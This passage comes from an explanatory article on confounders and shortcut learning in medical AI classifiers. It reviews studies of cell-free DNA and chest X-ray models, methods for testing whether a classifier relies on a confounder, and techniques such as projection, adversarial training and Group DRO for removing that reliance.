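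Berman, Erdman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels*, separated some of these effects in cancer patients. They traced fragments of 1,000 to 4,000 bases to delays in processing the blood, and fragments above 7,500 bases to cells that burst during processing. Some patients also had an excess of fragments shorter than 145 bases. This was not an artefact, but it seemed to reflect inflammation or another general reaction rather than cancer specifically.

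This makes the Alzheimer's finding somewhat more credible, because many of the 11 selected features measured the share of very short fragments. But that share also depends on the number of longer fragments. If the controls' blood had been left longer before processing, additional long fragments would have lowered their share of short ones, and the patients' share would have looked high by comparison. Goodfire's team reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person, which cancels changes that affect all regions equally but not those that affect some regions more than others.

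The second cohort also provides some protection against confounding, because it differed from the first in age, method of diagnosis and possibly laboratory conditions. Testing on it would not reveal a handling difference between patients and controls that occurred in both cohorts. The combined model was no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51. This is evidence against a confounder shared by all patients with brain diseases, but it doesn't rule out one that was absent from the Parkinson's samples.

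Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may be predictive because of confounders rather than the disease. Its method usefully identified what the classifier used, although explanation methods can mislead. Nobody can yet apply any of the three criteria with confidence. If the association reflects the disease, doctors could learn something new from fragment length. If it comes from how the samples were handled, it will disappear once laboratories treat all blood samples alike.

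### The case for using a stable confounder

Clark and colleagues argue that learning from confounded associations is "not inherently problematic". They imagine a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms doctors use for diagnosis and visible changes in medical images, where the symptoms and changes do not cause each other. If genetic testing were too expensive, a classifier could still predict the diagnosis from the images. Since both effects of the disposition are biological and stable, the classifier might work in many populations.

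Bell and Wang give a simpler example. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, but you could still predict the tide fairly well by measuring the light. This is a strong argument against treating the causal criterion as sufficient, because for pure prediction it matters only whether the association lasts.

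Causal features can also be unstable. A real effect of a disease can look different on a new scanner or in patients at an earlier stage. Some researchers think that even unstable features can be useful. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes an algorithm that uses predictions from stable features to work out how to use the unstable ones in each new setting. A classifier might then use the information in a confounder without assuming that the confounder's relationship to the label stays the same.

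Developers rarely test whether an association is stable. Clark and colleagues' analysis implies that three things must stay the same: how common the confounder is, how strongly it is linked to the diagnosis, and how it appears in the input. If the confounder is the hospital, these are its share of the patients, its rate of disease and the look of its images. All three can change at a single hospital within a few years.

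Bell and Wang found that researchers who object to correlations that fail to generalise rarely specify where those correlations should hold. No rule can work under every distribution, so a claim of stability means little unless researchers specify the hospitals, patients and machines it covers. Validation at several outside sites is still the exception in medical imaging, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developers' own assessment.

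The argument from stability therefore justifies relying on a confounder only after someone has tested that stability. Centuries of observations support the moon's effect on the tides, while the Alzheimer's classifier has had one external test, with 25 people.

### Fairness in new hospitals

A classifier's fairness can also change when it is used at a different hospital. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect three conditions or recognise a healthy chest. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation to predict the patient's age, race and sex. They measured a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the network missed illness.

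The networks encoded all of these attributes, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was as large as 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising a healthy chest, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. This suggests that the networks used demographic shortcuts but doesn't prove it, because a network can encode an attribute without using it.

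Methods designed to remove the shortcuts closed much of the gap on other patients from the same hospital, with little loss of AUC. Networks with higher AUCs in Boston also tended to have higher AUCs on five outside datasets. But in 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the outside datasets, and in 3 more the relationship was weak.

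In one example, a network trained on Stanford's CheXpert images wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy about equally often. On the Boston images, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men, a gap the developers could not have found in their own data.

On average over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, picking the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps in the new hospitals than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This result supports caution about demographic attributes even where they improve the score on the original dataset.

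Removing associated attributes isn't justified in every case, because definitions of fairness conflict. In the example of the disease that is more common in women, a classifier that uses only the marker misses 20 per cent of ill women and 20 per cent of ill men, so its error rates are equal. But it gives everyone with a positive marker an 80 per cent probability of disease, when the true figures are 88 per cent for women and 44 per cent for men. To give correct probabilities, the classifier must use sex, which makes the error rates unequal at most thresholds. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off in their networks for recognising a healthy chest. In networks with smaller fairness gaps, the accuracy of the probabilities tended to differ more between groups.

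Larger models have not eliminated the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in women, younger people and Black patients, and that these disparities were larger than those of radiologists.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the people who deploy a model should decide whether it may use demographic attributes as stand-ins for other causes of disease, because those causes vary with place and time. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead researchers, told Inside Precision Medicine that hospitals should thoroughly evaluate any outside model on their own data, and train their own models when they have enough data.

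## Tests that expose reliance on a confounder

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients will notice a shortcut only if the confounder and the disease are associated differently there than in the training data. Developers can instead break the association deliberately or examine which features the classifier uses.

### Confounder-only baselines

In the easiest test, developers train a new classifier on only the suspected confounder and measure how well it predicts the diagnosis. They need a record of the confounder for every sample, but they don't need the classifier they suspect of relying on it.

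Wan, Weinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing*, tested how well confounders alone predicted cancer in the data for a blood test that Freenome was developing. Institutions and biobanks in three countries supplied samples from 546 people with colorectal cancer and 271 without it. The main classifier used the number of cell-free DNA fragments from each protein-coding gene and reached an AUC of 0.92 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. But a classifier given only the institution that supplied each sample reached 0.87. The AUC was 0.72 for the processing batch alone, 0.71 for age and 0.69 for the processing date.

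A high baseline shows only how much the confounder could have contributed to the score. The DNA classifier may have ignored the institution or combined traces of it with signs of cancer. If the two signals were independent and normally distributed, signs of cancer with an AUC of only 0.80 would have been enough to raise the institution's AUC of 0.87 to 0.92.

A low baseline is more conclusive, because it limits what the confounder can explain. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks could identify a patient's race from several kinds of scan. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, so differences in build could explain little of the networks' performance. For mammograms, age and breast density together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the network, so they did not account for most of its performance.

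### Folds built around a confounder

Wan and colleagues then changed how they divided the samples for cross-validation. Random folds let every confounder keep its association with cancer, so they tried four alternatives:

- **By age:** each fold contains one age group, so the AUC within a fold compares only people of similar age.
- **By batch:** all samples from a batch stay in the same fold. Peculiarities of a batch that the classifier learned in training are then no help in the test.
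- **By date:** the folds follow the order of processing. This can reveal slow changes in the laboratory that affect several neighbouring batches.
- **By batch, balanced by institution:** whole batches stay together, and the researchers also discard samples to balance the institutions.

| Folds | Confounder alone, random folds | Confounder alone, these folds | DNA classifier, these folds |
|---|---|---|---|
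| Random | – | – | 0.92 |
| By age | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| By batch | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| By date | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Balanced by institution | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The middle column is meant to confirm that the folds work, but some of its results follow from the design. A classifier given only the batch has no basis for predictions on a batch absent from its training data, so 0.50 is almost guaranteed. The 0.51 for institution is more informative but very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.74. In some folds, the institution may still have been associated with cancer.

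Smaller training sets explain at least part of the fall from 0.92 to 0.83, so the full drop does not measure how much of the score came from the institution. The balanced folds left an average of only 264 samples for training, compared with 654 for the random folds. When Wan and colleagues trained on similarly small random samples, sensitivity also fell.

Balancing the folds changed the training data as well as the test data, so the 0.83 comes from new classifiers that had less opportunity to learn to recognise the institution. It estimates how well the method works without that shortcut. It doesn't measure how much the original classifiers relied on the shortcut, and they might have scored lower on balanced data.

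The remaining signal may not have been cancer, despite the score of 0.83. An estimate of how much of the DNA came from a tumour had an AUC of only 0.67, and the classifier did better than chance even among people with the least tumour DNA. The researchers suggest that it may have detected changes in other cells, such as immune cells. But an uncontrolled confounder could produce the same result, and they acknowledge that their folds do not control for all confounders at once.

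### Scores within strata

If developers can't retrain the classifier, they can score it separately for women and men, or for each hospital. This requires a record of the confounder for the test samples and enough people with and without the disease in each group. A threshold can work poorly for one group even when the AUCs are similar, as in the worked example, so error rates matter too.

Unequal error rates do not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CheXpert and set one threshold for all patients. Among images that showed a problem, the network wrongly labelled 23 per cent of those from Black patients and 20 per cent of those from white patients as "no finding".

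A network trained on a different collection, with a different mix of patients, made this error at the same rates on the CheXpert test images. The researchers then resampled the test set so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. The original network's error rate for Black patients fell to 20 per cent, which suggests the gap came mostly from the composition of the test set. Smaller gaps remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

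### Balanced and inverted tests

Developers can also run a balanced test on a classifier they have already trained, but few of their samples run counter to the association. If the clinic in the worked example discards samples until all four combinations of sex and diagnosis are equally common, it keeps only 40 of its 200 test samples. Weighting the rare combinations more heavily uses all 200, but the accuracy estimate is only about as precise as one from 72 balanced samples.

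Measuring the effect of a shortcut also requires a comparison with a model trained on balanced data. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. The networks' AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same association and 0.79 on a balanced test. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored 0.89 on both tests. The shortcut therefore lowered the AUC on the balanced test by about 0.10, slightly less than the difference of 0.13 between the first networks' two scores.

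A balanced test cannot separate the effects of attributes that occur together. If patients with pacemakers usually have a particular text marker on their X-rays, balancing the pacemakers will largely balance the markers too, so a drop in accuracy could come from reliance on either one. A balanced test also cannot show whether the classifier was wrong to use the attribute, as in the earlier example of a disease that is more common in women.

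An inverted test produces a larger drop, which makes reliance easier to detect. An AUC well below 0.5 is particularly strong evidence. An AUC that falls but stays above 0.5 is harder to interpret because the drop could also come from a shortage of training examples, as in the Alzheimer's brain scans.

### Shuffling labels and comparing predictions

*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) proposes shuffling the labels within each level of the confounder. In the clinic's data, this means shuffling the diagnoses among the women and among the men separately. Women still make up 90 per cent of those labelled as cases, but the tumour marker no longer predicts the diagnosis. If a classifier trained on the shuffled data scores above chance, it must have learned the confounder.

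The original classifier may not have relied on sex. Even if it used only a perfect marker of the label, training a new classifier on labels shuffled within each sex would still give an AUC of 0.90, because sex would be the only pattern left to learn. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that the score on shuffled labels measures the confounder's influence correctly only when the confounder accounts for the entire association between features and labels.

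The partial confounder test, from *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, examines the original classifier's predictions instead. Its null hypothesis is that the predictions are independent of the confounder among people with the same true label. The clinic's marker rule would satisfy this hypothesis because the marker is equally reliable in women and men. A classifier that used sex would violate it by giving healthy women higher scores than healthy men.

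The full confounder test has the null hypothesis that the confounder entirely drives the predictions. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* applies both tests to predictions from brain scans. A small p-value in the partial test is evidence that the confounder influences the predictions, while in the full test it is evidence that the confounder is not the only influence.

Neither test requires retraining. However, a p-value does not measure how much the confounder matters, and a large sample can make a trivial dependence statistically significant. The partial test can also wrongly indicate reliance on the confounder if the disease differs between strata. For example, if the men with cancer had larger tumours than the women with cancer, a classifier that detected only tumours would give the men higher scores.

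### Encoded information that a classifier doesn't use

Another approach is to examine the network's internal representations. Yang and colleagues replaced the last layer of their frozen networks with a new one that predicted age, race or sex. This shows whether a network has encoded an attribute, but not whether its original last layer uses it.

For example, suppose the last layer receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and predicts disease from *a* + *b*. If *a* − *b* encodes the patient's sex, a new layer can recover sex perfectly, even when *a* + *b* contains no information about it. Glocker and colleagues make the same argument with coloured shapes. They compare the method to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, because it flags every network that uses the attribute and an unknown number that don't.

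How strongly a model's features encode an attribute can differ greatly from how much a classifier uses it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, analysed 230,697 images with six foundation models. They subtracted from each model's features the part that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, such as sex. They then trained a simple classifier on what remained and measured how much its AUC fell.

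| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex most strongly, yet removing it made almost no difference. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding better predicted the effect of removing it, explaining about half of the variation. Removing heart failure had the largest effect. Relying on it may be legitimate, since heart failure often enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect around the lungs.

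The removal was incomplete, though, since a small neural network could still recover sex from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues therefore claim only that simple linear classifiers made little use of sex, and a network trained end to end might behave differently. When they tried a nonlinear removal method on five attributes, sex and race again mattered least.

### Shortcut testing

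Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, varied how strongly a network encoded an attribute and measured how its errors changed. They gave a chest X-ray network a second output that predicted the patient's age from the same internal features as the diagnosis. During training, they multiplied the adjustments from this output by a chosen number. A positive number made the features more informative about age, and a negative one made them less so.

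Researchers trained 125 versions of the network with different multipliers and random starting points. For each version, they measured how well its features predicted age and how much its error rates varied with age. If the network uses age as a shortcut, versions that encode age more strongly should have more unequal error rates. If it encodes age only incidentally, there should be no consistent relationship between the two measurements.

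In the main experiment, which used pleural effusion, the researchers trained models on the original data, a skewed selection and a balanced one. They also tested a classifier that identified acne. The table gives the rank correlation between age information and unequal errors, where 1 means they always rise together and 0 means no relationship.

| Training data | Difference in average age between classes | Correlation | p-value |
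|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, skewed | 11 years | 0.67 | less than 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 19 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Skewing the training data raised the average AUC slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90, so the networks with the strongest shortcut would have scored better on an ordinary test. The amount of age information a network encoded was again a poor measure of how much it relied on age. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, error rates changed by about 47 per cent per decade of life after skewed training and 1.6 per cent after balanced training.

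The acne classifier was much less sensitive for older patients, but Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main reason. Another possible reason is that acne looks different in older people. Their conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, even though the two results fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold.

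To run the test, developers need a record of the attribute and enough computing power to train many networks. The results can be misleading if the multipliers barely change the encoding, or if some groups are too small for reliable error rates. The test also shows only whether shortcut learning occurs under a given training procedure, not how much one finished network depends on the shortcut.

### Changing only the suspected attribute

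A more direct test is to change the attribute in an image and see whether the prediction changes. This is easy for a side marker, which DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays. Removing a pacemaker is harder because the software has to fill in the anatomy behind it.

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which creates realistic images by gradually removing noise. They added noise to an X-ray and reconstructed it with the model, while a second classifier steered the result towards an image with or without a pacemaker. A mask confined most of the changes to a small area.

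To check the method, they trained disease classifiers on datasets in which 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the diseased patients had the artefact. The disease was an enlarged heart when the artefact was a pacemaker, and a collapsed lung when it was a chest drain. The last two columns give the average change in the classifier's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Artefact, share in training | AUC, same association | AUC, balanced test | Fall after removing it | Rise after adding it |
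|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Pacemaker, 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Pacemaker, 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chest drain, 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Chest drain, 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Chest drain, 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The pacemaker results are convincing because the effect grew as the association in the training data got stronger, and almost disappeared when the data were balanced. Adding a chest drain to an image clearly changed the predictions, but removing one barely did, even for the classifier whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on the balanced test. Images with the drain removed may have kept traces of it or other signs of treatment. A developer who tested only removal would have missed most of the problem.

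The edits can also change too much. An image generator may have learned the same association as the classifier, so it might shrink an enlarged heart while removing the pacemaker. Even the classifier trained on balanced data changed its confidence by an average of 0.12 per image, although the rises and falls cancelled out. Weng and colleagues tried to limit unintended changes by training the steering classifier only on images of diseased patients. Their method needs examples labelled for the artefact. It suits small, visible objects better than attributes such as sex, which affect the whole image.

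### Many samples from few sources

In datasets with many images from only a few patients or bacterial strains, a classifier may score well by recognising the patient or strain. Wadduwage and colleagues propose a "proof-by-contradiction" test for this. They shuffle the labels between whole strains, so that all images from a strain still share one label, then retrain and retest the classifier. The p-value is the share of possible labellings that give an accuracy at least as high as the real labels do.

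They first tried it on handwritten digits, with 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. A network reached 98.5 per cent accuracy, but the p-value was 0.91 because the network could learn almost any other division of the ten digits equally well. When they rotated the digits in one class by at least 10 degrees, the p-value fell to 0.008 or less. Results for a small transformer were less consistent, and the p-value was often high despite the rotation.

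On microscope images of ten bacterial strains, a network identified antibiotic resistance with 72 per cent accuracy, but the p-value was 0.31, meaning that nearly a third of all labellings would have scored at least as well. Accuracy was similar for telling two species apart, at 77 per cent, but the p-value was 0.048.

The number of sources limits how low the test's p-value can go. In another task, three classifiers used the way bacteria scatter laser light to distinguish drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* from ordinary *S. aureus*. They were 70 to 80 per cent accurate, with p-values of 0.8 to 1.0. But five strains allowed only ten possible labellings, so even a perfect classifier could not have achieved a p-value below 0.1.

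The test needs only a record of each sample's source, not a suspected confounder. However, a classifier can pass it while relying on a confounder shared by all the sources in a class. If one laboratory had grown every resistant strain and another had grown the rest, the real labels would match the laboratories and most shuffled labels would not. Accuracy would then be higher with the real labels than with most shuffled ones, and the p-value would be low. In the digit experiment, the researchers treated rotation as a genuine signal, but a difference between two cameras could have had the same effect.

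### DECAT and changes in the mix of patients

In *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) propose DECAT, which also doesn't require the user to name a confounder. It is designed for models that combine two kinds of measurement from the same patient, such as a tumour slide and RNA. For each task, it classifies the predictive signal as shared by both measurements, specific to one, spurious or absent, or returns "indeterminate". To detect a spurious signal, it checks whether the pattern that predicts the label is stable between groups with different mixes of patients.

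The researchers tested DECAT on 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer. One classifier predicted from slides whether a tumour had many mutations. Its AUC fell by 0.24 when they compared only patients with the same type of cancer, so it had partly learned to recognise the type. The same comparison lowered the AUC by 0.08 for predicting age and by 0.06 for predicting TP53 mutations. DECAT flagged all three signals as spurious without information about cancer type, starting while the ordinary AUC was still high. In another test with 16 genes and five pathology models, DECAT raised more flags where the AUC fell more within cancer types.

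These results depend partly on how the researchers formed the groups. They filled one group with patients who had extreme values of the label or, for yes-or-no labels, the highest scores from the classifier. This guarantees that the groups differ somewhat in the pattern the classifier uses, so the test might also flag a strong but legitimate signal.

DECAT misses a confounder if the groups do not differ in it. In simulations of that situation, it identified direct confounding only 4 to 5 per cent of the time. It also usually detected only 5 to 20 per cent of proxies, which are attributes that stand in for the real signal.

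A passing result from DECAT can also be misleading. With two models that do not separate what two measurements share from what is specific to each, DECAT wrongly classified the signal as shared in 83 to 84 per cent of the real-data cases where it was not. Agreement between slides and RNA also does little to rule out a confounder such as cancer type, which leaves traces in both.

### Saliency maps and other explanations

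Saliency maps seem able to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. If the map highlights a watermark instead of the animal, a developer might conclude that the network relies on the watermark. Clark and colleagues tested this reasoning by applying five popular saliency methods to their cat and dog networks, which were trained on the confounded set, the balanced set or a set with no watermarks.

All five methods highlighted the watermark whenever it appeared in a test picture, however the network had been trained. The watermarked area typically received about twice as much importance as the average for the picture, and it received the most in networks trained without watermarks. Whether the watermark had been informative or irrelevant in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in this measure, compared with 45 to 67 per cent for whether the test picture had one.

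The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge filter, which does not use the network. When the researchers reversed the numerical encoding of brightness, some methods gave the watermark less importance instead of more, although the pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well. They conclude that the maps depend mainly on how much a feature stands out in the picture (its salience) and only slightly on what the network has learned.

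The study used ordinary photographs and five methods, so other methods may do better. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) tries to locate shortcuts from attribution maps, including cues that people cannot see. Clark's results are a reason to check such methods on networks known not to use the suspected cue.

Explanations are more useful for generating hypotheses that developers can test directly, as DeGrave's team did with side markers and Goodfire did with fragment length.

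### Finding a confounder to test

Most of these tests work only if someone suspects a confounder and has a record of it. This is easy for sex but much harder for a freezer fault or a change of reagent. The source-shuffling test and DECAT relax this requirement, but they still depend on knowing where samples came from or having groups of patients that differ in the right way.

Developers can look for more confounders by running a confounder-only baseline for every variable they have, including dates, machines and staff. They can also use the partial confounder test. Its creator applied it to models based on the brain scans of 1,865 people and found previously unreported confounders, as well as cases where standard corrections had failed to remove confounding.

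A classifier that passes a test for one confounder may still rely on another. Wan's classifier had an AUC of 0.91 when the folds separated the batches, which could have been mistaken for proof that laboratory differences did not matter. The AUC fell to 0.83 only when the researchers also balanced the institutions, which they could do because they knew where each sample came from.

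## Removing the shortcut, and what removal costs

If a test shows that a classifier relies on a confounder, developers can change how they collect the data, which inputs they give the classifier, or how they train it. Every remedy requires some way to distinguish the confounder from the intended signal, and the data do not always provide one.

### When the confounder and the label coincide

Suppose all the clinic's cancer samples came from women and all its healthy samples from men.

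| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 0 |
| Men | 0 | 100 |

Suppose too that the blood contains a perfect tumour marker. A rule based on sex and a rule based on the marker then agree about all 200 people. They differ only on men with cancer and healthy women, and the data includes neither group. Giving the missing groups more weight does nothing because there is nobody in them. Subtracting everything associated with sex would remove the marker as well. The clinic needs knowledge from outside the data, such as the fact that the X and Y chromosomes reveal sex.

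Even when all four cells contain people, developers may have no record of the confounder. *ZIN* (2022) proves that the features and labels alone cannot then reveal which feature is spurious, because a second process could have produced the same data with the two features' roles swapped. In its example of coloured digits, the label might represent the digit's shape and merely correlate with its colour, or the reverse. Alavi (2026) makes the same point about causal models in *Peel, Don't Whack*. Two such models can fit the training data equally well but imply that different features will stay reliable.

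Data from several hospitals can supply the missing information, but only if the confounder behaves differently across them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyse a simplified model with normally distributed features. If the confounder behaves the same way in every hospital, the intended signal can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one version of the model, doubling the difference in the confounder's behaviour cuts the number of samples needed to a quarter. Two hospitals where the confounder behaves in opposite ways may therefore be more useful than ten where it behaves similarly.

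### Preventing the association

If a laboratory assigns samples to batches at random, each batch will contain roughly the same mix of cases and controls. This protects against every difference between batches, including faults that nobody noticed. A laboratory cannot randomise a patient's sex or hospital, so recruiters have to match each case to a control of the same sex, age and hospital, which works only for recorded attributes.

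*Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a study that compared gene activity in people of European and Asian ancestry. Most of the European measurements were made two years before the Asian ones. Researchers who reanalysed the data concluded that this time gap was probably the source of more than 4,000 apparent differences between the groups.

Soneson and colleagues note that a well-designed study can also become confounded later if participants drop out or technicians change how they prepare the samples.

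### Resampling and editing the data

Developers can rebalance an existing skewed dataset by discarding samples until the confounder and the label are unrelated, or by repeating samples with rare combinations of the two until those are as common as the others. Repeating samples keeps all the data but adds no new people, and a large network may memorise the few people it sees often. Jabbour and colleagues add that resampling is hard to extend to many hospitals, and impossible for someone who has the trained model but not its training data.

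Developers can instead delete the features that carry the confounder, such as those from the sex chromosomes, or edit the confounder out of each sample. For images, a program might replace each background with a random one, so that the background no longer predicts the label.

Removing one shortcut can make a classifier worse for some people if another remains. Alavi proves this in a simplified model where attributes combine as they do in the clinic's worked example. There, being a woman multiplies the odds of cancer by 9 and a positive marker multiplies them by 4. Suppose that coming from hospital A also multiplies them by 3, and hospital B divides them by 3. A man from hospital A with a positive marker has odds of 4 × 3 ÷ 9, or 1.33 to 1, so if he has cancer, the classifier correctly labels him a case. If developers remove only the hospital shortcut, which was offsetting the error due to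 sex, his odds drop to 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44 to 1, and the classifier misses him.

If developers remove only the sex shortcut, the lowest odds for anyone with a positive marker are 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33 to 1. The classifier then correctly classifies everyone whose marker is correct, even though it still uses the hospital. Developers should therefore start with the strongest shortcut, and they can stop once the intended signal outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. In Alavi's model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst-affected group, although it can in other groups.

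Editing also introduces errors. If the program changes the signs of disease along with the background, the sample's original label becomes wrong. In one simulation with otherwise noiseless data, a single such error among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst-affected group to zero, although penalising large weights made training more tolerant of these errors. Alavi's full method beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks with automatically generated edits, but it performed better with exact edits.

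### Projecting the confounder out

ONION, the method that Liu and colleagues developed at Freenome, removes the confounder from the features before training. Let *X* be the table of features, with one row per person and each column centred on zero, and let *Y*ᵢ be the column of values for confounder *i*. ONION looks for a set of weights *w* that solves:

maximise *w*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*Y*ᵢ*Y*ᵢᵀ*Xw*, where *w* has length 1 and is perpendicular to every earlier *w*

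The product *Xw* gives each person a score, and the formula picks the weights whose score covaries most strongly with the confounder. The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate each feature's covariance with the first confounder. Scaled to length 1, these covariances are the weights *w*.
2. Subtract that direction from the data: *X* − *Xww*ᵀ.
3. Repeat with the next confounder on what is left.
4. Train the classifier on the remainder, and subtract the same directions from each new patient's features.

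The last step doesn't require knowing the new patient's sex or batch. By contrast, Liu and colleagues point out that ComBat needs this information for new samples and has to be fitted again, so developers cannot easily freeze a finished model for a regulator to review. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* also warns that if a laboratory normalises samples together, the prediction for one patient can depend on which other patients are in the group.

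ONION's weakness is that in skewed data the intended signal also covaries with the confounder. In the clinic, with women and positive markers coded as +1 and the rest as −1, the marker's covariance with sex is 0.48, simply because most of the women have cancer. ONION therefore removes some of the marker along with sex, and what remains is proportional to:

marker − 0.48 × sex

This score is unrelated to sex in the clinic's data, but it gives a man with a positive marker 1.48 and a woman with a positive marker 0.52. Its AUC would be 0.67 on a random held-out test, 0.80 on a balanced test and 0.93 on an inverted one, whereas the marker alone would score 0.80 on all three. ONION's scores on the Freenome data suggested the same kind of overcorrection.

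### Training against an adversary

Domain-adversarial training tries to make a network's internal features useless for predicting the confounder. The network has a shared part, which turns the input into features, and two outputs, one for the disease and one for the confounder. Training alternates between two updates, where *L* is the error of the output concerned, θ stands for the weights and α is the step size:

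- **Disease:** the shared part and the disease output both move to reduce the disease error, θ ← θ − α × d*L*(disease)/dθ.
- **Confounder:** the confounder output moves to reduce its own error in the same way, but the shared part moves in the opposite direction, θ ← θ + α × d*L*(confounder)/dθ.

The plus sign marks the reversed gradient. During training, the confounder output learns to detect remaining traces of sex while the shared part learns to remove them. Unlike ONION, this method can also remove nonlinear traces.

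But gradient reversal has the same difficulty with skewed data. In the clinic, the marker alone would predict sex correctly 74 per cent of the time, so the reversed gradient discourages the network from encoding the marker. Developers can remove this conflict by first rebalancing the data so that the marker no longer predicts sex.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a classifier can do badly on small groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the error in the group where it is currently highest. In the clinic, the groups would be the four combinations of sex and diagnosis. The sex rule misclassifies every man with cancer, so its worst-group error is 100 per cent. The marker rule's worst-group error is 20 per cent, so Group DRO would select the marker rule despite its lower average accuracy.

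Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels during training. It trains one network, finds the training examples that network misclassifies, and trains a second network with more weight on them. In the clinic, the first network would label every woman a case and every man a control, so the second would give more weight to the female controls and male cases. However, mislabelled samples would also receive extra weight, and developers still need group labels in the validation data to choose the settings. Neither method helps when a group has no training examples.

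Medical studies now use both methods as baselines, but some comparisons may understate how well the methods can perform. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), for example, ran them with their creators' recommended settings and did not tune them to its own data.

Another approach is to train a network normally, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer on a balanced dataset, which can be small because the layer has few weights. This works if the network has encoded the intended signal but relies on it too little. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training is guaranteed to produce good enough features only if the intended signal is less noisy than the confounder. Otherwise, the frozen layers may not have learned the signal well.

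### Borrowing features from another disease

Jabbour and colleagues retrained the last layer without any balanced data on the disease they wanted to detect. They had made age match the diagnosis perfectly in training, so two of the four combinations of age group and diagnosis had no examples. They instead used outside knowledge from a second diagnosis, pneumonia, which was not associated with age in their data.

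They first trained the whole network on two large public X-ray collections, then on pneumonia. Next, they froze the encoder (every layer but the last) and used the skewed data only to train the last layer, which combines the encoder's 1,024 features into a prediction of heart failure. The table gives AUCs on a balanced test set of 111 patients. It also shows how well the heart failure score predicted the attribute itself. That AUC would be about 0.50 if the classifier ignored the attribute.

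| Training | Heart failure, skewed by age | Age | Heart failure, skewed by sex | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, no earlier X-ray training | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| All layers, after public X-rays | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Last layer only, after public X-rays | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Last layer only, after public X-rays and pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

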